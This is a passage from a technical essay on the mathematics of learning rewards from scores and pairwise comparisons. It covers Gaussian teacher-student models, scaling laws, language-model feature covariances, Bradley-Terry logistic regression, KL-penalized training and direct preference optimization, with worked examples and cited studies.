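Because everything is Gaussian, the teacher's score splits into a linear function of the student's features and a remainder independent of them. The student can learn the first part, and the remainder acts as noise. Suppose the student cannot observe courtesy, to which the rater with four weights gave a weight of 0.8. If courtesy has a correlation of 0.5 with length and none with the other features, a student with unlimited data gives length a weight of −0.4 instead of the rater's −0.8, because long answers tend to be courteous.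 The rest of courtesy's contribution leaves an error of 0.12 that more data cannot reduce.

To apply the model to real images, Loureiro and colleagues treated the true labels as the teacher's scores. They prove that the many linear teachers that reproduce these labels all give the same predicted learning curve. Computing the curve requires only the variance of the labels, the covariance of the student's features, and the covariance between those features and the labels. They estimated all three from the full set of 70,000 images, then predicted the error of students trained on smaller samples.

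For ridge regression, the predictions matched on both handwritten digits and a set of clothing images, where the task was to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. For the clothing images, the student's features came from the hidden layer of a neural network, captured at different stages of its training. The network had 2,352 hidden units, but after 200 passes through the data the features' covariance had only 380 nonzero eigenvalues. The formula still worked, even though these features were not Gaussian and their variances were far from equal. According to Loureiro and colleagues, this is because the error of ridge regression depends on the data only through covariances, which behave similarly in large samples for many distributions.

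The method failed in three situations. It mispredicted the share of clothing images that were wrongly classified, because that share depends on more than variances and correlations. It also failed for logistic regression on photographs of animals and other objects, although it had worked for logistic regression on artificial images from a generative network. Its predictions also diverged from the measured error as the training sample approached the full data set. By then, a student in the model would have recovered the teacher and made no errors, while the error on real images stayed above zero. The failure for logistic regression is the most serious for learning from preferences, because fitting the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons is a form of logistic regression.

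### Power-law variances and scaling laws

The error of large neural networks often falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern called a scaling law. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2020) cites exponents of 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling, so ten times as much data lowers the error by only 13 to 19 per cent.

When all inputs have equal variance, the error curve cannot have an exponent that depends on the task. Without noise, the error falls linearly with n and reaches zero at n = d. With noise and plentiful data, it falls as 1/n for any teacher.

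Suppose instead that the variance of the k-th strongest direction is k⁻ᵃ, with a above one and many more directions than examples. Without noise or a ridge, the general equation gives R proportional to n⁻ᵃ, which is about the variance of the n-th direction. The student therefore learns most of the first n directions and little of the rest. If the k-th direction contributes k⁻ᵇ to the variance of the teacher's scores, the directions beyond the n-th contribute roughly n^−(b−1) in total. The feedback factor 1/(1 − g) approaches a, a constant, so the error also scales as n^−(b−1). If the teacher's weights are equally large in every direction, b equals a. With a = 1.5, the error then falls as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it tenfold.

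The exponent cannot exceed 2a, however quickly the teacher's contributions decrease. The student omits a fraction of each weight proportional to n⁻ᵃ even in the strongest directions, and squaring this gives n⁻²ᵃ. Spigler and colleagues prove the equivalent rule for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large fixed set of features. Their proof assumes the training inputs lie on a regular grid, but simulations with random inputs approached the same exponents.

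They also tested the explanation on images. From the share of the labels that lay beyond the n strongest directions, they predicted exponents of 0.36 for handwritten digits and 0.07 for small colour photographs. The measured exponents for kernel regression were about 0.4 and 0.1.

Solvable models of neural scaling laws use the same mechanism. In one of these, the power-law random features model, the input variances follow a power law and the student sees random combinations of the inputs. The number of combinations limits how many directions the student can learn, much as the number of examples does. This explains why error can fall as a power of model size as well as of the amount of data.

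Noise in the scores changes the exponents. Without a ridge penalty, the part of the error due to noise settles at (a − 1)σ², and more data do not reduce it. With a matched prior, the error keeps falling, but with an exponent of 1 − 1/a. For a = 1.5, this exponent is one third, compared with one half in the noiseless case.

### How unequal language-model features are

At every layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers measure the covariance of these activations and often summarize it by the effective rank, which equals the number of directions when all variances are equal and falls towards one as a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. For two directions with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives an effective rank of 1.38 out of 2.

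The variances in language models are much further from equal than that. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits power laws to the activations of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and reports exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3. With an exponent of 1.2 and 4,096 directions, the strongest direction would have about 22 per cent of the variance, and the top tenth of directions would have 88 per cent. The effective rank would be about 110, less than 3 per cent of the 4,096 directions.

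The same paper finds that the exponent rises with depth in the network and falls during training. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) fit the exponent only to lower-ranked directions, early in training, and plot values of roughly 0.6 to 1. They also find that models trained with different batch sizes can reach the same loss with different spectra. Within a family of models, those with a flatter tail early in training went on to need less data. They also measure the gradients of individual held-out sequences, and find that how concentrated these gradients are differs between architectures.

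Other measurements also show very unequal variances. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that in Meta's Llama models, what a single layer adds to the activations is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which one direction dominates a layer because a few tokens have activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. Part of the inequality may come from language itself. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power-law covariance for word embeddings from the fact that a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

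The activations most relevant to a linear reward are those of the last token in the last layer, because developers often use them as the input to task-specific layers. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured these activations in two families of open models and found power laws there too. In an 8-billion-parameter model's later training, their effective rank rose during direct preference optimization (which fits the model to pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The covariance therefore changes during preference training, which the linear model with fixed features does not allow.

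A direction can have high variance without being important for the task. Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0 to 96.6 per cent. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) selects directions by their effect on the model's predictions instead of their variance, and finds that a small set matters far more than the rest. The two results are compatible if many of the influential directions have modest variance. In that case, the question-answering task resembles the weak-direction teacher more than the strong-direction one. Neither paper measures how human preferences line up with the covariance, so it is unclear which teacher a typical rater resembles.

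### Whitening and the prior

Despite these measurements, the equal-variance assumption has a reasonable defence. Dividing the input along each principal direction by its standard deviation, which is called whitening, gives uncorrelated features z = Σ^−1/2 x with variance one. Multiplying the weights by Σ^1/2 then leaves every score unchanged, so a teacher that is linear in the old features is also linear in the new ones.

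Several results hold for any covariance. With a flat prior and more examples than features, R is zero and g equals α, so the error is σ²α/(1 − α). The main peak stays at n = d. A matched prior still gives the lowest expected error, and its posterior variance is correct on average. Bodin and Macris also show that the relation between training and test error behind generalized cross-validation holds for any covariance.

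Whitening does change results that depend on the prior, because it changes the prior itself. If every original weight has prior variance γ², the whitened weight in a direction with variance λ has prior variance γ²λ. Loureiro and colleagues' general theorem includes the same correction, using Σ^−1/2 to convert the whitened weights back before applying the penalty. A student that whitens its inputs and then uses the same prior variance in every direction therefore changes its assumption about the teacher, and expects every direction to contribute equally to the variance of the scores.

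In the example with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and n = d/2, a student with whitened inputs has a relative error of 50 per cent for every teacher. Whitening reduces the error for the weak-direction teacher from 150 to 50 per cent, but raises it for the strong-direction teacher from 17 to 50 per cent. The original and whitened students have the same data and flat priors, so the difference comes entirely from how they choose among weights that fit the data equally well.

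The effect is larger with variances like those of a language model. With 4,096 directions whose variances follow a power law with exponent 1.2, a teacher with equally large weights in all of them, and 410 noiseless examples, the general equation gives an error of 21 per cent of the variance of the teacher's scores before whitening and 90 per cent after. Whitening also turns the power-law learning curve into a straight line. It is difficult at this scale because the weakest direction has about 1/22,000 of the variance of the strongest. The student would have to magnify the weakest direction almost 150 times more than the strongest, along with any error in measuring it.

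The best scaling depends on which directions the teacher uses. *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart, 2020) studies nonlinear students that treat all input directions alike. In regression, the exponent of their learning curve does not improve when the target depends on only a few of the inputs. In a classification task whose labels depend on a single input, shrinking all the other inputs reduces the error. In high dimensions, a tenfold shrinkage cuts the error by nearly 80 per cent, by the paper's formula. This gain requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant to the teacher, which cannot be learned from the covariance of the inputs.

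## Learning a linear reward from comparisons

In this section the student learns from which of two answers a rater preferred, instead of from numerical scores. The reward is still linear in fixed features, but the noise now comes from the Bradley-Terry model. This changes how much information each example gives about the teacher. It can also mean that the prior determines the size of the learned rewards, even when there are more examples than features.

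### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let answers A and B have features x_A and x_B, and let δ = x_A − x_B. The reward gap between them is m = w_T·δ/√d, so the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). This is logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, with δ as the input and no constant term. For the two answers scored earlier, δ is (1, −0.5, −2, 2), w_T·δ is 1.2 and m is 0.6.

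Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this version of the model to work by Springall in 1973 and explain why language models need it. A public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models by users' votes had more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In preference training, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Scoring answers from shared features avoids this problem and also gives scores to answers that no one has compared.

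If the two answers are independent and their features have variance S² in every direction, δ has covariance 2S²I. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which lowers the variance of δ. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5 on every feature, the variance in each direction falls to S². Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing answers to different prompts, assuming that a single function of the features gives the reward for every prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) assumes instead that the reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt and that the student's features may not capture. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels this term, but it remains as noise in comparisons across prompts and in scores of single answers.

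### The information in one comparison

Record the verdict as c = 1 if A wins and c = 0 if B wins. The logarithm of its probability is c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p), and the derivative of this with respect to the student's weights is (c − p)δ/√d. The Fisher information, which sets the accuracy that a large sample allows, is the average outer product of this derivative with itself. Since c − p has variance p(1 − p), one comparison contributes

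p(1 − p) δδᵀ/d.

A numerical label for the reward gap, with Gaussian noise of variance s², contributes δδᵀ/(s²d) to the Fisher information. A comparison therefore provides as much information as a numerical label with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Reward gap m | Probability that the better answer wins | Equivalent noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
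| 3 | 0.95 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |

When the gap between two items is large, the outcome of comparing them is nearly certain in advance, so observing it adds little information. With S² = 1, the gap has a variance of 2 across random pairs and p(1 − p) averages 0.18, which corresponds to a noise variance of 5.5.

Isotropic features no longer give equal information in every direction, because the teacher's choice is most predictable for the pairs that differ most along its weight vector w_T. With S² = 1, the comparisons contain only 55 per cent as much information about the component of w along w_T as about a perpendicular component. The student therefore learns the relative importance of the features sooner than the overall size of the rewards.

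With a flat prior and many comparisons per feature, the generalization error is about 2.75α. The rater who gave numerical scores with a noise variance of 0.25 produced an error of about 0.25α, so the student needs eleven times as many comparisons as scores to reach the same error. Most of this difference comes from how noisy the Bradley-Terry model assumes raters to be. Sun and colleagues derive the model from annotators who perceive each reward with an individual error and pick the answer that seems better, where the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. If these annotators reported the gap they perceived, each report would contribute δδᵀ/(3d) to the information about the reward. Recording only the winner keeps three quarters of that information for an evenly matched pair and 54 per cent over random pairs.

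Lopsided pairs also have an advantage, because a student can misjudge a large gap and still rank the two answers correctly. Doubling all the teacher's rewards raises the squared error by about half but quadruples the variance of the rewards, so the error falls by about 60 per cent as a share of that variance. A student can therefore reproduce the rankings of a rater with stronger preferences more easily, although each verdict contains less information about the weights.

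### When one weight vector fits every comparison

If some weight vector correctly predicts the winner of every training comparison, statisticians call the data separable. Scaling up that vector always raises the probability the model assigns to every observed outcome, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates a result by Thomas Cover for verdicts that are coin flips, unrelated to the features. When d is large, the data are almost certainly separable if n is below 2d and almost certainly not if n is above 2d. A student can therefore fit pure noise perfectly with up to twice as many comparisons as features. With noisy numerical scores, a perfect fit is possible only up to n = d, because each score fixes an exact value, while a verdict fixes only a sign.

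Candès and Sur prove that a sharp threshold also exists when the verdicts depend on the features. This dependence makes the data easier to separate, so the student needs more comparisons before its weights are finite. For a teacher with S² = 1, their formula gives about 2.5 comparisons per feature, and the number grows without limit as the reward gaps grow. The covariance of the features affects the threshold only through the variance of the reward gap. Whitening, which greatly changed the learning curves in the previous section, does not affect separability, because any weight vector that separates the original data has a counterpart that separates the whitened data. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold from Gaussian features to a wider family of distributions and from logistic regression to similar models of binary outcomes.

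With separable data, only the prior fixes the scale of the reward. Suppose that a rater compares ten pairs in which the answers differ by one unit of accuracy and nothing else, and picks the more accurate answer every time. A Gaussian prior subtracts w²/(2γ²) from the log-likelihood, and the most probable weight w on accuracy then solves

10/(1 + exp(w)) = w/γ².

For γ² = 1, 100 and 10,000, the solutions are about 1.6, 5.2 and 9.3. From the same ten verdicts, the student therefore assigns a probability of 84, 99.5 or 99.99 per cent to the more accurate answer winning the next comparison. If a developer trains without a prior and stops after a fixed number of steps, the stopping time determines the scale instead.

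The scale of the learned reward does not affect how it ranks answers, so a test that counts correctly ranked pairs cannot detect a wrong scale. The scale does matter when a developer weighs the reward against a penalty, as in preference training.

### The covariance of the compared pairs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. They restrict the weights to a maximum length B, which rules out infinite solutions, and assume that no feature vector is longer than L. If the comparisons span every direction, then with probability at least 1 − ε the mean squared error in the predicted reward gaps of the training pairs is at most a constant times

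(d + log(1/ε))/(q²n),

where q is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward gap of LB. The error therefore falls as d/n, as it does in ordinary regression with plentiful data. The factor 1/q² is a pessimistic allowance for lopsided pairs. At LB = 3 it is about 490, whereas the large-sample calculation gives a factor of at most 22 when no gap exceeds 3.

This bound applies to pairs like those in the training data. The relevant covariance is the average of δδᵀ over the training pairs, so a feature that never differs within a pair has zero variance. If developers compare only answers of equal length, the bound does not limit the error in the weight on length. The prior then determines that weight, just as it does in directions that the data don't span when there are too few numerical examples.

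Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the student has. To remedy this, they consider every weight vector compatible with the comparisons, rate each way of answering by the lowest reward that any of these vectors gives it, and choose the one with the highest rating. This rule avoids answers whose reward is uncertain, and its loss falls as 1/√n if the comparisons cover the features of the best answers.

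Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, measure coverage by how much the compared pairs differ in the direction where they differ least. Their guarantee weakens as the variance in that direction shrinks, so it is poorly suited to language models, whose feature variances are very unequal.

Correlations between features can also make many comparisons uninformative. A case study in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) scores each answer on truthfulness and instruction-following, and the rater always prefers the answer with the higher weighted average. When one answer is better on both, the rater prefers it for any positive weights, so the comparison provides no evidence about how the rater trades off the two qualities. Each answer is better on one quality in half of all pairs if the qualities are uncorrelated, but in only one pair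 in five if their correlation is 0.8.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, test how much coverage matters when the features come from a language model. They define the connectivity of a data set, which for a linear reward depends on the direction in which the training pairs vary least relative to the test answers. They then train four linear rewards on the frozen features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public data set, and test all four on answers from one of these sets, UltraFeedback.

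| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Learned reward margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two sets with low connectivity give the lowest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the two sets' focus on safety, since UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Four data sets are weak evidence, and connectivity does not predict the order within either half of the table. The test labels also come from another reward model rather than from people.

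The margins suggest that the scale of these rewards has little meaning. If the rewards are in Bradley-Terry units, a gap of 10 implies that the preferred answer wins more than 99.99 per cent of the time, far above the measured accuracy. Separability may partly explain this, since the Llama model has 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs give only 2.4 per feature, close to the threshold of 2.5 calculated above for moderate reward gaps.

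### Sparse rewards

A rater may care about only a few of an answer's features, which a Gaussian prior cannot express. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show how much a better-shaped prior can help. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error in the reward gaps is of order

k log(d/k)/n

instead of d/n. For d = 2,048 and k = 92, this is about a seventh as large, leaving aside constants that the theory does not determine.

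Reaching this rate exactly would require searching through all sets of k features, which is impractical, so Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero makes many of the estimated weights exactly zero. In general, they can guarantee only an error of order √(k log d/n). The faster rate, k log d/n, requires that no weight vector concentrated on a few features gives nearly the same reward to both answers in every pair. A stricter version of this condition requires every entry of the covariance matrix of the feature differences to be within 1/(32k) of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. With four relevant features, this allows correlations of at most 0.008, so the condition nearly assumes isotropic features again.

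In simulations with 100 features, the sparse prior helped most when few weights were nonzero and data were scarce. Yao and colleagues also trained a linear reward on the 2,048 frozen features of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On one of their two data sets, the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3 per cent and left about 4.5 per cent of the weights nonzero with 800 comparisons and 7.5 per cent with 3,200.

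This does not show that human preferences are sparse. The number of nonzero weights grew with the data, and the penalty produces zeros whether or not the teacher's weights have any. The baseline had no penalty, and its training data were almost certainly separable because 3,200 is below 2d, so part of the improvement may come from having any prior at all. A fairer test of the prior's shape would use a Gaussian prior of well-chosen width as the baseline. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating isotropic features leaves them isotropic and the reward linear, but it usually makes a sparse weight vector dense, and a language model's individual features may not match the qualities raters care about.

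In *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine sparse feature weights with a separate score for each item, and prove that the student can recover both even when features outnumber comparisons. They apply the method to horse racing, where the same horses run repeatedly. The method is harder to use for language models because most answers appear in only one comparison.

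### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single reward, which must account for the odds in every pair that includes it. If the model is right, the log odds of A over B, log(p/(1 − p)), equal A's reward minus B's, where p is the probability that A is preferred to B. The log odds of A over B and of B over C must then add up to those of A over C.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies raters who violate this rule because some differences are harder to notice than others. The rater's attention multiplies the true reward gap, so raters can split almost evenly over a large gap that is hard to see, just as they do over a small one. Suppose that answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that attention shrinks the gap between A and B to 0.1, between B and C to 0.5, and between A and C to 0.1. Raters still choose the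 better answer more than half the time in every pair. But when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average share of wins, which is 52.5 per cent for A and 54.9 per cent for B. The fit therefore ranks B first, and more data would not correct this. Better features would not help either, because the reward model must still assign each answer a single number.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, a student with unlimited data in general finds the reward function whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so collecting different pairs from the same raters can change the learned reward. In a simulation, the researchers altered a set of preferences so that no reward could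 explain them but the closest reward stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the student came about equally close to that reward with both sets, but its average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 for the original preferences and 0.066 for the altered ones.

Nika and colleagues find that the loss of a model trained on the learned reward increases by a constant when the true reward is not linear in the student's features. They compare training on a learned reward with direct preference optimization, which does not fit a separate reward.

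Another problem is that pairwise comparisons can hide disagreement among raters. If half of the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly, long answers win half of their comparisons with short ones, as if nobody cared about length. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such groups and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

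Xing finds that violations also occur in practice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models, the log odds around cycles of models differ from zero by more than sampling noise explains. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but so could differences in users' tastes. In a separate data set of perceptual judgements, response times differed between large and small gaps, so they could help distinguish a close pair from one that is hard to judge.

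### Trained features and selected pairs

Many reward models have a linear final layer, which replaces the layer a language model uses to predict words. But developers usually train the layers beneath it too, as Zhu and colleagues note of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. The features those layers produce then adapt to the comparisons, and a prior on the final layer constrains only part of the model. When Yao and colleagues trained all layers, their sparsity penalty on the final layer raised accuracy by only 0.9 per cent.

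The compared pairs are not random either, because developers choose which models write the answers and sometimes construct the answers themselves. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward always exists if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are generated independently of each other. They warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong when someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

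The choice of rejected answers also determines what the student can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if all of them are obviously bad, the student may learn broad preferences about refusals or formatting but not subtle truthfulness. In the linear model, such pairs differ little along the direction of truthfulness, and the preferred answer is so predictable that p(1 − p) is close to zero. Even with many such pairs, the prior would mostly determine the weight on truthfulness.

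## Training on preferences while staying near a reference model

Once a reward is known, training can change the student's answers to increase the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. From here on, x describes a question and y is the answer, a single number. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, so the student is now a policy, a probability distribution over answers. Its answers to x follow a normal distribution with mean μ = w·x/√d and variance s². The reference model has weights w_ref, mean μ_ref = w_ref·x/√d and the same variance.

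### The penalty as a prior on the weights

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the student from the reference, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of their densities over the student's answers. For two normal distributions with the same variance it equals (μ − μ_ref)²/(2s²). Averaging over questions gives

(w − w_ref)ᵀΣ(w − w_ref)/(2ds²).

Training maximizes the average reward minus T times the divergence from the reference model. With isotropic inputs, this divergence is S²|w − w_ref|²/(2ds²), which has the same form as the penalty from a Gaussian prior centred at w_ref. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this correspondence, in which the logarithm of a policy's prior probability is −T times its divergence from the reference, plus a constant.

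With unequal variances, the KL penalty for changing a weight is proportional to the variance λ along its direction. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, the penalty for the same change is nine times as large in the strong direction as in the weak one. Weight decay towards w_ref would penalize both changes equally. The KL penalty therefore implies a prior variance proportional to 1/λ, which is the prior of a student that whitens its inputs.

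### The best policy for a given reward

For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus T times the divergence is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/T)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the student's divergence from π*.

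Suppose the reward is −(y − μ_R)², so that μ_R is the best answer. Both factors in π* are then Gaussian in y, and their precisions (inverse variances) add: 1/s² from the reference and 2/T from the reward. With t = T/(2s²), π* is a normal distribution with

mean (tμ_ref + μ_R)/(t + 1) and variance s²t/(t + 1).

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result in different notation. This result is also the answer to a textbook Bayesian problem, in which a quantity has prior mean μ_ref and prior variance s² and is then measured as μ_R with noise variance T/2.

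The table takes one question with μ_ref = 0, s² = 1 and μ_R = 3. The reference model's expected reward is −10.

| T | Mean of π* | Variance of π* | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −7.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 5.1 |

As T approaches zero, the student gives the same answer every time. Korbak and Perez call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

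A student whose variance is fixed at s² has the same best mean. Its best weights are (tw_ref + w_R)/(t + 1), where w_R are the weights that produce μ_R. This holds for any Σ because the covariance affects the reward and the penalty equally. At T = 1, the student's weights move two thirds of the way from w_ref to w_R in every direction. Weight decay set to move them equally far in directions with variance 1 would move them 78 per cent of the way in directions with variance 1.8 and 29 per cent in directions with variance 0.2.

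Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during preference training. Korbak and colleagues mention this regularity, but their Bayesian account does not explain it. The Gaussian model partly explains it. If a fixed-variance student moves its mean a distance m towards a target at distance Δ, its reward rises by 2Δm − m², and the square root of the divergence is m/(s√2). The reward is therefore nearly linear in the square root of the divergence until the student has covered a good part of the distance. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives the corresponding approximations, in which the reward changes linearly with the weights and the divergence quadratically, for any smoothly parameterized policy near its reference. These approximations do not explain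 why the relation would last throughout training.

### Direct preference optimization, step by step

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the student on comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = T log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + T log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the question, so it cancels in the reward difference between two answers to the same question. DPO then replaces π* with the student, so the student's weights determine a reward difference for each pair of answers. Training adjusts the weights to make these differences best explain the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

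For the Gaussian student, with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the squares of the answers cancel because student and reference have the same variance. The implied reward difference is

T(w − w_ref)·x(y₊ − y₋)/(√d s²).

DPO is therefore logistic regression with x(y₊ − y₋) as the input and T(w − w_ref)/s² as the weights.

When the comparisons are separable, the DPO likelihood keeps rising as w moves away from w_ref. The loss has no separate penalty to stop this, because T only converts weights into implied rewards, so the student stays near the reference only if training ends early. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability.

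Even the exact solution π* can make the worse answer more likely. In the example with T = 10, an answer of 1.5 earns 4 more reward than an answer of 0.5. The reference model's log odds for the better answer are −1, and the reward adds 4/10, so the log odds under π* are −0.6 and the worse answer is still 1.8 times as likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases DPO and penalized reward maximization have different objectives. That seems too strong for a student that can represent any policy, because Kim and colleagues show that π* minimizes the DPO loss on Bradley-Terry verdicts for any reference. Both methods would therefore leave the worse answer more likely.

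Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a low DPO loss guarantees only that training has usually raised the better answer's odds relative to the reference. By that standard, the student in the example counts as right about this pair, because it raised the better answer's log-odds from −1 to −0.6.

### A reward the student cannot represent

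The teacher's quadratic reward gives the true difference

2μ_R(y₊ − y₋) − (y₊² − y₋²).

A fixed-variance student can match the part proportional to y₊ − y₋, but no choice of w produces the squared terms. Its implied reward is linear in y, so it can represent a preference for higher values but not a preference for y = 3 over all other values. If the student's variance could also shrink to s²t/(t + 1), the student would match both parts exactly.

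More data does not fix this. Suppose raters compare unlimited pairs of answers sampled from the example's reference, which lie around 0. The reward rises steeply there, with a slope of 6 at y = 0, and the line that best explains the verdicts has a slope of about 5.4. At T = 1, this moves the student's mean to 5.4, far beyond the best answer of 3. The student's expected reward is about −7, compared with −2 for the best fixed-variance policy, which has a mean of 2. Including the penalty, the student's total is about −22, worse than the −10 it would have had without training. The answers 1.5 and 0.5 are both much less likely than under the reference. Practitioners have seen this effect in language models and call it likelihood displacement. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to similarities between answers, which cause an update meant for one answer to affect others.

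The slope does not depend on T, so the overshoot is small when the penalty is strong. At T = 10 the student's mean is 0.54, close to the correct 0.50.

The result also depends on which answers the raters compare. If the pairs come from a normal distribution centered at 3, the reward has no average slope among them and the student's mean stays at 0. If the student generates the pairs itself and updates gradually, its mean converges to the best fixed-variance mean when preferences are weak enough for the logistic function to be nearly linear. With preferences as strong as in the example, it stops somewhat short of that value.

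Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee show that, in general, the closest reward that DPO can express depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, as in reward modelling. They construct an example with three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a one-parameter policy that can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability and lowers the second's, even though the second answer is the best. At T = 1, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, even with unlimited data and a reference that gives all three answers equal probability.

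Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training answer an adjustable reward correction and allows only corrections that would not change the best policy near the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Its accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. The corrections could also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons, so the gain does not establish that misspecification was the cause. The supporting theory requires a strong penalty. In the Gaussian example, the corrections would absorb the squares but still put the mean at 6 when T = 1, and at 0.6 when T = 10.

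### Better answers to compare

Kim and colleagues avoid this misspecification by letting the student adjust both its weights and its variance. They prove that DPO with unlimited data reaches π* if the compared answers cover every possible value. They also repeat the training, using each trained policy as the reference for the next round. After k rounds, the distance from the student's mean to the teacher's answer is t/(t + k) times the original distance. In the example with T = 1, the mean is 2 after one round and 2.4 after two. Ten rounds at T = 1 give exactly the same policy as one round at T = 0.1. Repeated training therefore gradually removes both the original reference's influence and the variety of its answers.

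They also analyse best-of-K sampling, which compares the best of K sampled answers with one more ordinary sample. This changes the curvature of the DPO loss at the start of a round, and higher curvature generally makes the loss easier to minimize. If the teacher's answer is δ standard deviations from the student's mean, the curvature for large K approaches (1 + δ²)/2 times its value for two ordinary samples. In the example δ starts at 3, so the curvature can be up to five times as high. Once δ falls below one, choosing the best sample lowers the curvature, because the two answers are then usually closer together.

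Their language-model experiment starts from an 8-billion-parameter model and the UltraFeedback comparisons. They train one version on the original data. For a second version, they replace the preferred answers with the best of several samples from the reference model, as scored by a reward model. A third version adds another round of training, with samples from the newly trained model. The second version beat the first in 52.7 per cent of matchups. The third beat the second in 52.1 per cent and the first in 58.6 per cent. Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of better answers, and that effect is small. The extra round changes the reference model as well as the data, so its gain may partly come from keeping the model less close to the original.

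### Reward modelling or DPO

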